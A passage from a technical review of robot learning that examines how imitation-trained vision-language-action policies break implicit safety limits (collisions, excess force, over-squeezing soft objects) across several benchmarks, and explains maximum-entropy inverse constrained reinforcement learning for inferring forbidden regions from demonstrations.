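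Fan and colleagues also ran a small trial on a real low-cost robot arm, the SO-101. They trained SmolVLA, a compact VLA model, on 200 teleoperated demonstrations recorded on the same arm and had it put four packaged goods into a box, ten times each. The arm has no force sensor, so one of the researchers judged from video whether another object visibly moved or the package slipped. The policy succeeded in 26 of 40 runs. In 4 of those 26, the package slipped or fell too early but still ended up in the box, and in one of these 4 the arm also moved another object. Across all 40 runs, the arm moved another object five times, four of them in failed runs. With so few runs, the true share of successes that are unsafe could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%.

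### Are the policies copying their teachers?

Some of these violations may come from the demonstrations rather than from poor copying, since a perfect copy would repeat the demonstrators' violations too. If, for example, the operators moved the cookie box by more than 5 mm in 15% of their recordings, imperfect copying would account for only 8.5 percentage points of a policy's 23.5% violation rate. Fan and colleagues scored the policies but not the human demonstrations, so their results don't show how much each source contributes.

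The operators may not have minded if the box moved. If so, the 5 mm limit is only the researchers' limit, and a policy that breaks it has not missed an implicit constraint, because the operators were not following one.

Some indirect evidence suggests that policies copy violations from demonstrations. For each of 58 tasks, Fan and colleagues looked for the policy with the smallest share of unsafe successes. On 26 tasks, even this policy had some unsafe successes, and on 15 its share was at least 20%. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit. The lowest share was 89.5% for a knob-turning task in LIBERO, 76.7% for moving an object from the counter to a cabinet and 57.1% for starting a microwave. When policies with different architectures all break a limit in the same task, the likely causes are that the task requires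 it, that the demonstrations contain it or that the simulator exaggerates the force. On the other 32 tasks, at least one policy succeeded without any violation, so those tasks do not require one.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 eight times from each of 20 starting positions per task, to collect examples for a later attempt to make it safer. When the task was to pick up a bowl standing on a small dish, the policy succeeded safely in some runs and unsafely in others from 19 of the 20 positions. It can do the task safely, but often doesn't. One would expect this from either a faithful copy of a mixture of careful and careless operators or an imprecise copy of careful operators who worked with little room to spare.

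Scoring the demonstrations would settle the question, but someone would first have to replay them in the simulator to obtain the forces and positions. The scoring itself takes little compute. Fan and colleagues scored 600 recorded episodes in 1.3 seconds on one processor core.

### Obstacles the demonstrations did not contain

In the original LIBERO tasks, objects rarely get in the arm's way. Hu and colleagues added obstacles to 16 of these tasks to make a benchmark called SafeLIBERO. Each task has two versions, one with an everyday object near the target and one with the object directly in the arm's path. Each of the 32 scenarios has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. A collision does not end an episode, so the robot can still complete the task after one.

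They tested versions of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT (a variant of OpenVLA) that had been trained for LIBERO but not on the new scenes. When the policies could only shift the hand, π0.5 stayed collision-free in 18.7% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 15.1%. When they could also rotate it, the figures were 17.1% and 5.7%. The 5.7% figure is doubtful because the four group results it should be calculated from average 11.3%. Even if 11.3% is correct, both policies collided in more than four out of five episodes.

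Task success also fell. On the unchanged LIBERO tasks, Fan and colleagues measured success rates of 96.6% for π0.5 and 97.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. With the obstacles and full hand movement, the rates were 57.8% and 26.2%. Hu and colleagues observed that the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up.

Even so, π0.5 completed many tasks despite a collision. It collided in 82.9% of episodes and succeeded in 57.8%. These rates add up to 140.7%, so at least 40.7% of episodes included both a collision and a success. At least 70% of its successes therefore involved a collision.

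Hu and colleagues did not measure how often a policy that ignores obstacles would avoid collisions. It would presumably hit nearly every object in its path but miss some that only stand near the target, so a collision-free rate of 17% is compatible with a policy that barely reacts to obstacles. The rate does not predict how often π0.5 would collide in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately placed objects where collisions were likely. They did this to test AEGIS, their method for correcting a policy's actions before the robot executes them.

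The same thing happened on a real robot. Hu and colleagues took a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large teleoperation dataset, and ran it without further training. Their robot matched the one in DROID. In two tasks, including putting a cup in a bowl, the policy drove the arm straight into the obstacles. DROID covers many real rooms, and π0.5 also learned from images and text from the web, so the collisions suggest that broad earlier training is not enough to produce avoidance. This evidence is weak because it comes from a video and Hu and colleagues give no counts.

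### Demonstrations with obstacles in the way

Cui and colleagues trained policies on the kind of data that LIBERO lacks. A person chose only a few key positions of the robot's hand relative to the target object, such as the one just before the grasp. A motion planner called cuRobo, which was given the exact position of every obstacle, then computed a collision-free path between them. The researchers generated 500 candidate demonstrations for each of 40 tasks and kept the 19,664 that passed a visual check. The demonstrations varied in object positions, the robot's starting pose, lighting, textures and camera angle.

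They then used behavior cloning to train eight VLA models on these demonstrations. The tests have three levels of difficulty, and the hardest contains things that the demonstrations never showed. In the two groups of tasks that concern obstacles, the middle level has moving ones. π0.5 did best overall, with these success rates:

| Task group | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | What is new at the hardest level |
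|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping an object in a suitable place | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% | How the object is turned |
| Working with a person | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% | The wording of the instruction |
| Avoiding obstacles on the table | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% | The shape of the obstacles |
| Avoiding a hand that holds something | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% | The held object and the posture of the hand |

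New obstacles made little difference to π0.5, but it had far more trouble when the object it had to grasp was in an unfamiliar orientation.

Policies succeeded in 51% to 63% of episodes in the two avoidance groups, and where the results separate collisions from other failures, most failures involved no collision. In the hardest tasks with a hand, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes, collided in 10.0%, and did neither in the remaining 38.7%. Cui and colleagues report that policies often stopped or wavered until time ran out, moved the arm into a position from which it could not continue, or picked up the wrong one of two similar objects. The planner, which had perfect knowledge of the scene, succeeded in 87.0% of these tasks and never collided.

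π0 illustrates how little a success rate alone reveals about safety. It learned from the same demonstrations and succeeded in 0.7% of the easiest tabletop episodes. This figure would be the same for a robot that hit an obstacle every time and for one that never moved.

Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 500 per task helped π0.5 only slightly. Its collision rate in the hardest hand episodes fell from 12.7% to 10.0%, and its success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.3%. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that more data makes a policy safer. But if these rates come from the usual test, with ten attempts at each of five tasks and three training runs, each covers 150 episodes, and the difference between 19 collisions and 15 could easily be chance.

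They also changed one aspect at a time in the easiest tabletop tasks, where π0.5 normally collided in 2.7% of episodes. New object positions raised the rate to 6.3%, a different camera angle or starting pose raised it to 4.7%, and unfamiliar objects raised it only to 3.3%. The success rate stayed between 56.3% and 60.7% throughout, so it would not have shown the increase in collisions. The policy seems to cope better with an obstacle that looks different than with one in a new position, although these differences are also small in absolute terms.

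In the most informative test, the researchers removed all the obstacles, and π0.5 went straight to the target. A policy that had memorized the detours, or had tied them to something else in the scene such as a stripe on the tablecloth, would still have made them. Every demonstration for these tasks had obstacles in it, so π0.5 cannot have copied the direct path from a recording of an empty table. This suggests that it was reacting to the obstacles themselves. Cui and colleagues show the result in pictures and do not say how many runs they made or how often the arm took the direct path.

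Because the demonstrations came from a planner, these results have limited implications for human demonstrations. A planner accounts for every obstacle and responds consistently, whereas a person may misjudge a distance, take a wide arc out of habit or let the gripper graze something. The planner's data therefore link obstacles to detours much more clearly than teleoperation data would. They also contain no known collisions, so a policy that collides after this training cannot have learned to do so from the demonstrations.

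### Does the difference come from the demonstrations?

The results for π0.5 agree with the earlier prediction that a cloned policy will avoid collisions in changed scenes if varied obstacles made the demonstrator change course, and will fail to avoid them if no obstacles did.

| | Hu and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles in the demonstrations | Rarely in the way | Often in the way and in varied positions |
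| Source of the demonstrations | People | A planner, with key positions chosen by people |
| Test | Everyday objects near the target or in the path | Unfamiliar objects held in a hand |
| After a collision | The episode continues | The episode ends as a failure |
| Episodes with a collision | 82.9% | 10.0% |

The difference is large, but the two studies are not a controlled test of the prediction. They use different tasks, and nobody knows how often a policy that ignores obstacles would collide in each. Hu and colleagues chose positions that were likely to cause a collision, while the obstacles in Cui and colleagues' scenes may be easier to avoid by luck.

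The lower collision rate is also partly due to harmless failures, such as stopping halfway, which do not show that the robot can avoid the obstacle. Counting only the episodes that ended in a success or a collision, π0.5 collided in 10.0 out of 61.3, or about 16%. That is still far below 82.9%, so stopping halfway explains only a small part of the gap. The amount of data probably does not explain it either, because π0.5 collided in only 12.7% of episodes after training on 50 demonstrations per task.

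A more serious alternative explanation is that policies avoid obstacles after this training because the planner's demonstrations are so consistent. If so, the same number of human recordings with obstacles would help less. Fan and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously. Policies trained for LIBERO often push the cookie box, even though it stands next to the bowl in a familiar LIBERO scene, so having an object nearby in the demonstrations is evidently not enough to make a policy avoid it. This is consistent with the prediction if the operators did not change course for the box, but we cannot check whether they did without scores for the demonstrations.

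Cui and colleagues' method would make a proper test fairly easy, because the same planner could generate one set of demonstrations with obstacles in the way and another with the same objects pushed to the edge of the table. Repeating the test with teleoperated demonstrations would show whether the result also holds for human operators, whose detours are less regular.

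## What happens to force limits and fragile objects?

A robot can avoid hitting a vase by staying away from it, but it has to touch an egg to lift it, so the implicit constraint is a limit on force, which depends on the object and the task. Researchers have begun to record force and touch during teleoperation and use them as inputs to policies. This often raises success rates, but there is much less evidence that it makes robots gentler. In one simulated benchmark, policies squeezed soft objects too hard in up to 24% of their successful runs, although this never happened in the demonstrations.

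### Two millimeters and 20 newtons

A simple model treats contact as a spring. If the arm presses a distance *d* past the point of first contact, the force is

$$F = k\,d ,$$

where *k* is the stiffness. Suppose *k* is 10,000 N/m and the operator wipes a whiteboard with 30 N, which corresponds to 3 mm. A policy that goes 2 mm too deep presses with 50 N, and one that stays 2 mm too shallow presses with only 10 N. The same 2 mm hardly matters when a cup passes 20 cm from a vase. The behavior cloning loss treats all these errors alike, so a policy can copy positions almost perfectly and still get the force badly wrong.

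Pressing 2 mm further into soft foam with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m would add only 2 N. At 100,000 N/m, the same 2 mm would add 200 N, which is the total force Fan and colleagues allow for any contact.

The robot's controller also affects the contact force, because it usually acts like a second spring between the commanded and actual positions. An arm with a controller stiffness of 1,000 N/m pressing on a board with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m has a combined stiffness of about 909 N/m, so a 2 mm error in the command adds only 1.8 N. A soft controller makes copying errors less dangerous but also makes the arm less precise.

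The commanded position often lies slightly inside the surface, and its gap from the actual position indicates how hard the arm is pressing. A policy that copies the commands therefore also copies the force, as long as the surface is in the same place. If someone mounts the board 2 mm closer and the combined stiffness is 10,000 N/m, the arm presses 20 N harder with the same commands.

A camera may not show the difference. In an image 224 pixels wide that spans a meter of table, each pixel covers about 4.5 mm. A wrist camera is closer, but the fingers tend to hide the point of contact.

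### What the operator feels

In one common form of teleoperation, the operator moves a small copy of the robot arm, called the leader, and the robot, called the follower, tracks the leader's joint angles. Most leader arms have no active motors, so when the follower hits a table, the operator feels nothing and can keep pushing. With a controller stiffness of 1,000 N/m, commanding a position 5 cm below the table's surface makes the follower press on the table with 50 N.

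Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FACTR* that, without force feedback, the follower often lost contact with the object in tasks such as lifting a box with two arms. The controller then applied large torques in response to the large gap between leader and follower, and the follower jerked forward faster than its speed limits allowed.

One teleoperation system drives motors in the leader arm with a scaled-down version of the external torques that the follower senses, plus some damping to prevent oscillation. It doesn't transmit the follower's own friction and inertia, so the operator mostly feels contact. A user study with four tasks compared it with a leader arm that lacked both force feedback and motorized gravity compensation. With the force-feedback system, people had a 64.7% higher completion rate, needed 37.4% less time and rated ease of use 83.3% better, though force feedback may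 not explain the whole improvement. These results don't establish how much less force people applied.

If operators can't feel contact, their recordings may contain unintended jolts, which behavior cloning treats as expert behavior. An operator who is trying not to break an egg may still exceed its force limit. With force feedback, the recorded forces should be closer to what the operator considers acceptable.

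### Adding force to the policy's inputs

Liu, Li and colleagues trained policies with and without the follower arm's torque readings on box lifting, dough rolling, picking up soft fruit and pivoting an object against a corner. These readings stay near zero until the arm touches something, so a network given them directly tends to rely on the images instead. The FACTR method blurs the visual input early in training and gradually sharpens it, which forces the network to use the torque readings first.

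*ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on π0. Five operators used a virtual-reality headset and controllers to record 244 demonstrations of inserting a plug, inserting a USB drive, pressing a pump bottle, wiping a whiteboard and peeling a cucumber. The data include estimates of the force and torque at the arm's tip. The policy combines these estimates with image and language features in a module that sends each piece of information to one of four small networks.

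| Average success rate | No force input | Force added directly | Force with the study's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTR, four tasks with unfamiliar objects | 21.3% | 61.2% | 87.5% |
| ForceVLA, five tasks | 37.3% | 40.2% | 60.5% |

Force readings can also make a policy worse. When Yu and colleagues added them directly to π0-FAST, a variant of π0, its average success rate fell from 31.0% to 14.2%. They suspect the readings disrupt the variant's compact internal representation, which it learned without force data.

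As in LIBERO, getting a plug into a socket by pushing harder still counts as a success. Some observations suggest better control of force than with cameras alone. In FACTR, for example, the camera-only policy smashed the dough instead of rolling it. But the main results of both studies include no figures for peak force or damage, even for the soft fruit.

The closest test in ForceVLA changed the starting height of the pump bottle and measured success under torque limits. ForceVLA succeeded in 88.9% of trials, compared with 66.7% for π0 without force input and 77.8% with it, but π0-FAST also reached 88.9% without force input. The rates are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests about nine trials per policy, too few to distinguish eight successes from six.

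Evaluations of more recent models still emphasize task success. *FR-VLA* (2026) learns from the images and instruction how much the force readings should influence the action, and reports the highest mean success rate over six stages of real-world tasks. *FAVLA* (2026) predicts when contact forces will change and updates its actions more often at those moments. It succeeded in 88.8% of trials on average, 19.2 percentage points above the best baseline. The paper also reports lower peak contact forces, which is the result relevant to force limits.

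### Counting damage

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measure harm directly in simulation. Each object starts with 100 health points and loses some when forces, temperatures or liquids exceed its limits. For forces, the simulator splits each contact into a part along the object's acceleration, as in a knock, and a part across it, as in a squeeze against a fixed surface. It adds up the sizes of these parts to get *F*<sub>∥</sub> and *F*<sub>⊥</sub>. The health lost in one step is

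$$d_{\text{mech}}=\Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp}-E,\;0\big).$$

The weights α and β set how sensitive the object is to knocks and squeezes, *E* is the load it can tolerate, and Λ determines how quickly it loses health beyond that. The published settings imply very different limits for household objects:

| Object | Damage from a pure knock begins at | Damage from a pure squeeze begins at |
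|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 15 N | 30 N |
| Vase | 30 N | 60 N |
| Coffee cup | 150 N | 300 N |
| Box of crackers | 2,000 N | 250 N |
| Bag of flour | 1,500 N | 1,500 N |

The vase loses 20 points in a single step from a 32 N knock, because the knock exceeds the limit by 2 N and Λ is 10. The same knock destroys the wineglass and leaves the coffee cup unharmed. The researchers set these values by hand to roughly approximate fragility, and users can change them.

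Balaji and colleagues used this measure to test whether operators are gentler when a live display shows them each object's health. For five tasks, including picking up an egg and wiping a counter, operators recorded half the demonstrations with the display and half without it. The appendix lists 360 demonstrations in total, although other parts of the paper give 90 and 450. They then trained policies on different subsets of the demonstrations and counted a run as safe only if the robot completed the task and every object's health stayed above 95 points.

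On the counter-wiping task, the policy trained on all the demonstrations completed the task in every run, but safely in only 35% of them. Across the tasks, policies trained only on demonstrations recorded with the display completed the task safely substantially more often. Removing harmful demonstrations or harmful moments from the full dataset also helped. These policies received outlines of the relevant objects and the arm's position and speed, but no force readings. Safer demonstrations can therefore reduce damage even when the policy can't sense force.

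A small test on a real arm supports the same conclusion. The researchers transferred two policies to the arm for each of two tasks, shelving a cereal box and pouring water near a laptop, and ran each policy ten times. The policies trained without the damage information behaved unsafely in 75% of runs, compared with 15% for those trained on filtered demonstrations, and completion rates were similar. The harms were events such as knocking over bottles or spilling water, so this test is more about where the robot moves than how hard it presses.

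Existing VLA models did poorly on the same measure. Without any training on these tasks, Nvidia's GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of simulated runs, but only 4% of runs were successful and free of damage. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs, and safely in 8%. Rewarding a policy only for completing the task doesn't teach it to be careful either. A policy trained from scratch to put down a plate quickly learned to drop the plate. When trained with a penalty for damage, it put the plate down safely in over 80% of runs.

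### Squeezing harder than any demonstration

Fan and colleagues' results do not show which violations the policies copied and which came from imperfect copying. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the first possibility in *SoftVTBench*. Their simulated robot picks up pastries and foam-like shapes and puts them into a basket or onto a plate. A physics model tracks points throughout each object and measures how much the object's shape changes, after subtracting its overall motion. The policy never receives this measurement.

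To set each object's deformation tolerance, the researchers had a script grip the object at many widths, from loose to tight. The tolerance is the 90th percentile of peak deformation among the grips that held the object securely. It is a benchmark rule and doesn't mark the point at which a real pastry would tear.

A script then recorded the demonstrations, choosing grip widths from the range that neither dropped the object nor exceeded the tolerance. Among the 2,000 demonstrations with soft objects, none went over it. The policies that learned from these demonstrations did go over it. The table shows results from 500 runs per policy in the tasks that vary the object:

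| Policy and input | Task completed | Completed within tolerance | Share of successes that squeezed too hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, cameras | 37.4% | 33.6% | 10.2% |
| Diffusion Policy, cameras and touch | 40.0% | 30.4% | 24.0% |
| π0.5, cameras | 41.6% | 38.4% | 7.7% |
| π0.5, cameras and touch | 41.4% | 35.0% | 15.5% |
| FastWAM, cameras | 62.0% | 58.0% | 6.5% |
| FastWAM, cameras and touch | 57.6% | 54.4% | 5.6% |

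FastWAM, a model that learns to predict video as well as actions, did best. In a second group of tasks, where the robot had to choose between two identical objects, it squeezed too hard in as few as 0.7% of its successful attempts, so the tolerance is achievable. Perfectly compliant demonstrations were not enough to keep the other policies within that tolerance.

Some objects leave little room for error. The jaw opening can vary by 26 mm between the loosest and tightest acceptable grip on a white swirled pastry, but by only 2.6 mm on one with a panda face. If a policy aims for the middle of the smaller range, an error of just over 1.3 mm puts the grip outside it. Violations are likely to be more common with such objects.

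Touch data didn't reliably help under familiar conditions. For Diffusion Policy and π0.5, the share of successful trials in which the policy squeezed too hard roughly doubled when it received touch data. This doesn't prove that touch data makes policies rougher, since each figure comes from a single training run and the two versions of Diffusion Policy also used different batch sizes. Touch data looked more useful when Jing and colleagues changed the lighting or the object's mass or stiffness, and it raised the rate of completion within the tolerance in five of six comparisons.

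The type of gripper command also affected how often the robot squeezed too hard. A version of π0.5 with touch that could only open or close the gripper did so in 31.7% of its successful trials with varied objects, about twice as often as the version that could choose how far to close it.

Deformation and force are also different limits. If a gripper closes to the same width on an object half as stiff, the spring model predicts the same deformation but half the force. The results for FastWAM with cameras fit this fairly well, since its median peak deformation rose only from 0.49 to 0.55 of the tolerance when the researchers halved the stiffness. On an object twice as stiff, the same grip could stay within a deformation limit but exceed a force limit.

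### What force recordings can reveal about the limit

Suppose an operator lifts the cup ten times without damaging it, with peak grip forces between 4 N and 7 N. Then 7 N is safe for this cup and this grip. The recordings don't show that 8 N is unsafe. If *L* is the unknown limit and *F*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the force in demonstration *i*, all they establish is

$$L \;\ge\; \max_{i,t} F_i(t).$$

More demonstrations may raise this lower bound, but only up to the hardest grip the operator is willing to use. If the operator grips just firmly enough not to drop the cup, the demonstrations show more about when it slips than when it breaks.

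The soft-object benchmark has a known tolerance, so it shows how far off a limit guessed from demonstrations could be. Half the demonstrations peaked at or below 43.3% of the tolerance, and 95% at or below 71.3%. Taking the 95th percentile as the limit would therefore set it 28.7% too low. In one set of runs, Diffusion Policy with touch had a median peak of 69% of the tolerance, and a quarter of its runs reached about 97% or more. A cap at 71.3% would have been over-conservative, interfering with at least a quarter of those runs, including some that stayed within the real tolerance.

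Even the lower bound holds only under certain conditions. Pressing a bag of flour with 40 N doesn't show that a wineglass can withstand 40 N, so recordings of different objects can't simply be pooled. The sensor also has to measure the force that matters, and the demonstration must not have caused unnoticed damage.

An upper bound on force needs a different kind of evidence. The operator's detour around the vase suggests a constraint because the straight route would have been faster. Gripping a cup harder usually saves no time, so a gentle grip doesn't imply that a harder one is forbidden. When wiping a board, however, pressing harder can save time. Suppose the operator presses with 10 N and needs six passes, while 20 N would clean the board in four. If the operator cares only about finishing quickly and knows that pressing harder would help, the limit must be at least 10 N but less than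 20 N.

The operator may also have pressed lightly because pressing hard is tiring. This is much less likely in teleoperation without force feedback, where pressing harder takes no extra effort, but then the operator may not know how hard the robot is pressing.

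## How can a forbidden region be inferred from paths that avoid it?

If experts never took a better route that was available to them, a constraint probably forbids it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often an unrestricted expert would have used the route. One 6-step trip around the vase could be a whim, but ten in a row are hard to explain that way if the 4-step route was available each time.

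Quantifying this inference requires a model of how experts choose routes. Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, as do most later inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods. In this model, the expert usually picks a good route, sometimes picks a worse one, and never picks a forbidden one.

### The evidence in ten detours

Let τ be a trajectory, meaning one complete trip, and let *C* be the set of forbidden states and actions. The model gives the trip the probability

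$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)}\;e^{\beta r(\tau)}\;\mathbb{1}_C(\tau).$$

Here *r*(τ) is the trip's total reward, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the trip avoids everything in *C* and 0 otherwise. *Z*(*C*) is the sum of the exponentials over all allowed trips, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how carefully the expert optimizes. At β = 0 every allowed trip is equally likely, and with a very large β the expert almost always takes the best one.

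The name comes from the general principle of choosing, among all probability distributions consistent with the data, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out (*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

With β = 1, the cup example gives these probabilities:

| Route | Reward | Exponential of the reward | Probability if nothing is forbidden | Probability if the straight route is forbidden |
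|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | -4 | 0.0183 | 0.787 | 0 |
| Left detour | -6 | 0.0025 | 0.107 | 0.5 |
| Right detour | -6 | 0.0025 | 0.107 | 0.5 |

A single detour is 4.69 times as likely if the straight route is forbidden as if it is allowed. Ten independent detours, in any mix of left and right, are 4.69<sup>10</sup>, or about 5 million, times as likely. Even if only one table in a thousand had a forbidden straight route, the odds after ten such detours would be about 5,000 to one in favor of the constraint.

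The factor per recording is 1 + e<sup>2β</sup>/2, which grows quickly with β. An expert who picks routes at random (β = 0) would take the straight one a third of the time, and ten detours from such an expert favor the constraint by only 58 to one. The calculation also assumes the recordings are independent. If one operator chose a side on the first trip and repeated it nine times out of habit, the ten recordings provide little more evidence than one, and the odds are closer to 5 to one than to 5 million to one.

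### Forbidding what an expert would have liked to do

For *N* demonstrations, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^{N}}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i).$$

If *C* forbids any part of a demonstration, the product is zero. Otherwise the exponentials are the same for every *C*, and only *Z*(*C*) changes. Each route that *C* removes makes *Z*(*C*) smaller and the demonstrations more likely, and removing high-reward routes has the largest effect. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out as much of an unrestricted expert's behavior as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

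Taken literally, this means forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated. If all ten operators went left, forbidding the right detour as well would double the probability of each recording and improve the likelihood by another factor of 1,024, although the right detour is harmless. Scobee and Sastry limit the problem by considering only small constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature (any property of a step that the designer has listed, such as touching glass). Their algorithm adds these one at a time:

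1. Compute how an expert would behave under the constraints found so far, which at the start means no constraints.
2. For each candidate constraint, compute the share of that expert's trips that would break it at least once.
3. Discard every candidate that a demonstration breaks, and pick the one with the largest share from the rest.
4. Check how much this candidate would improve the match between the predicted trips and the recorded ones. If the improvement is no larger than a chosen threshold, stop without adding it.
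5. Otherwise add it and return to the first step.

Suppose five operators went left and five went right. Every position that only the straight route crosses has a share of 0.787 and appears in no recording, so the algorithm adds one of these positions as a constraint. Because they all have the same share, the algorithm can't determine whether the forbidden position is at the vase or one step before it. The model now predicts each detour half the time, which matches the recordings, so the algorithm stops.

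Step 4 measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{\tau}P_D(\tau)\,\ln\frac{P_D(\tau)}{P(\tau\mid C)} .$$

*P*<sub>D</sub>(τ) is the share of demonstrations that follow τ. The divergence depends only on these shares, whereas the likelihood also changes with the number of recordings, which would make a fixed threshold hard to choose. In the example, the first constraint lowers the divergence from 1.55 to 0. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1, which rejects constraints that barely lower the divergence but can't make up for a gap in the demonstrations. If all ten operators had gone left, the method would still forbid the right detour, because doing so would lower the divergence by 0.69.

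Adding constraints one by one may miss the best combination. Finding that combination is a version of the maximum coverage problem, for which no fast exact method is known. Scobee and Sastry prove that two constraints chosen one by one rule out at least 75% as much of the unrestricted behavior as the best possible pair. The guarantee falls toward 63% as more constraints are added.

The first test of the algorithm used a simulated 9-by-9 grid and 100 demonstrations. The algorithm identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, all of which were real constraints, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was on the right, so an expert would hardly ever have wanted to make that move, and its absence from the demonstrations did not indicate a ban. A constraint can be inferred from demonstrations only if it changes what the expert does. With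 fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints matched the demonstrations closely, but many were false.

In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers had divided into cells one foot wide. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its cells, because avoiding the cells it had already chosen made a path unlikely to enter the others. It also marked three cells where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold would have caught more of the obstacle but could also have marked more cells wrongly.

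### From a list of candidates to a neural network

The algorithm needs a finite list of candidates and a model of how each action changes the state. A robot arm moves through a continuous space, which provides no such list. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) creates one by dividing the space into cells, and shows that constraints inferred on the cells of a simple pendulum also apply to the continuous system. This is practical for two variables, since dividing each into ten gives 100 cells. A seven-joint arm has 14 position and velocity variables, so the same division would give 100 trillion cells.

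*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the list with a neural network ζ(*s*, *a*). Its output lies between 0 and 1 and should be close to 1 if action *a* is allowed in state *s*. The score of a whole trip, ζ(τ), replaces the indicator in the likelihood. It is the product of the scores of the trip's steps, so it is high only if every step has a high score. For example, a 6-step trip with a score of 0.9 at each step gets 0.53 overall.

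Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the demonstrations more likely. The direction of the adjustment is

$$\nabla_\theta L\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\ln\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\;-\;\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\ln\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where the τ<sub>i</sub> are the expert's trips and the τ̂<sub>j</sub> are trips by a policy trained to maximize reward under the current network's constraint. The first term raises the score wherever the expert goes. The second lowers it wherever the policy goes. Where both go equally often, the terms cancel.

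The method therefore alternates between training a policy with reinforcement learning, using 1 - ζ as the cost, and updating ζ by comparing the policy's trips with the experts'. In the cup example, the first policy takes the straight route on 79% of its trips and the experts never take it, so the straight route's score falls. The policy takes each detour on 11% of its trips and the experts take each on 50%, so the detours' scores rise. After enough updates, the policy avoids the straight route and its trips resemble the experts', so the updates shrink toward zero.

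This takes several rounds because blocking one shortcut often exposes another. If there were also a 5-step route that skims the rim of the vase, a policy barred from the straight route would take that next, and blocking it would require another round of updates. A classifier trained only once, on expert trips and unconstrained trips, is never corrected this way. In the experiments, robots trained with such a classifier did much worse.

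The network's outputs never quite reach 1, so every trip has a small cost and no policy could satisfy a bound of exactly zero. The method therefore trains the policy under a very small positive bound, even though it is meant to infer a hard constraint.

### The regularizer and the importance weights

A flexible network can easily learn to forbid everything outside the demonstrations. To discourage this, the method adds a regularizer, a term that makes some solutions less attractive regardless of how well they fit:

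$$R(\theta)=-\delta\sum_{\tau}\big|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big| .$$

The sum runs over both the expert's and the policy's trips, and δ is a fixed number at least 0 and less than 1. The term is largest when every score is 1, so lowering a score is worthwhile only if it improves the fit to the data by more than it reduces the term.

In a simplified version, suppose that all ten operators went left and that each forbidden route carries a penalty of 1 point, weighed against the average log-likelihood per recording. Forbidding the straight route raises that average by 1.55, which is more than the penalty. Forbidding the right detour as well adds only 0.69, which is less. With a penalty of 0.5, both gains would be large enough, and the harmless detour would be forbidden again. Forbidding the straight route gains more because that route earns more reward, so its absence is more surprising. The recordings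 don't show how large the penalty should be.

Training a new policy after every small update to the network would take very long. The method therefore reuses trips from an older policy and gives each step an importance weight

$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{\zeta_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{\zeta_{\text{old}}(s,a)} .$$

If the score of a step has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4 since the old policy was trained, the step counts half as much, because the new policy would take it less often. The weights become unreliable as the network changes. If the scores of all six steps in a trip halve, for instance, the trip gets a weight of 1/64. The method monitors an upper bound on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and trains a fresh policy when this bound exceeds a limit. In tests on one simulated robot, both the weights and this stopping rule were important for good results.

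Tests of the whole method used a small track game and two simulated walking robots. On the track, the agent should drive laps, but it gets 3 points for every step onto a golden tile, so an unconstrained agent steps back and forth on one tile and outscores the expert. The walking robots move backward more easily than forward, and the hidden constraint forbids positions more than 3 units behind the start. In all three cases, the trained agents performed about as well as the expert and kept to the constraint. The larger robot's state consists of 113 numbers, far too many to divide the possible states into a list of cells. But a camera image 224 pixels on each side contains about 150,000 numbers, and a limit on how far back a robot can go is much simpler than "don't knock over anything fragile."

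When the expert and the policy visit many of the same states, one term raises the scores of those states while the other lowers them. Liu and colleagues note that this slows training and can lead the network to classify safe states as forbidden. One remedy in their survey is to first find states that are reliably infeasible, then train the classifier with those as the negative examples.

### When the expert doesn't control the outcome

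The exponential formula assumes the expert chooses a whole trip. If the arm sometimes slips, the expert chooses only the actions, and chance partly determines the resulting trip. Suppose a 4-step route runs close to the vase and ends in a collision on 3% of trips. The formula treats "take the close route and don't slip" as an option the expert could choose.

Ordinary entropy has the same flaw. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the entropy of a trip splits into the randomness of the surroundings and the randomness of the expert's choices, so maximizing the total would favor an action merely because its outcome is hard to predict. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the expert's choices, given what the expert could know at each moment. Maximizing it makes the probability of an allowed action at each step proportional to e<sup>Q</sup>, where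 *Q* is the reward for that step plus the average value of what may follow.

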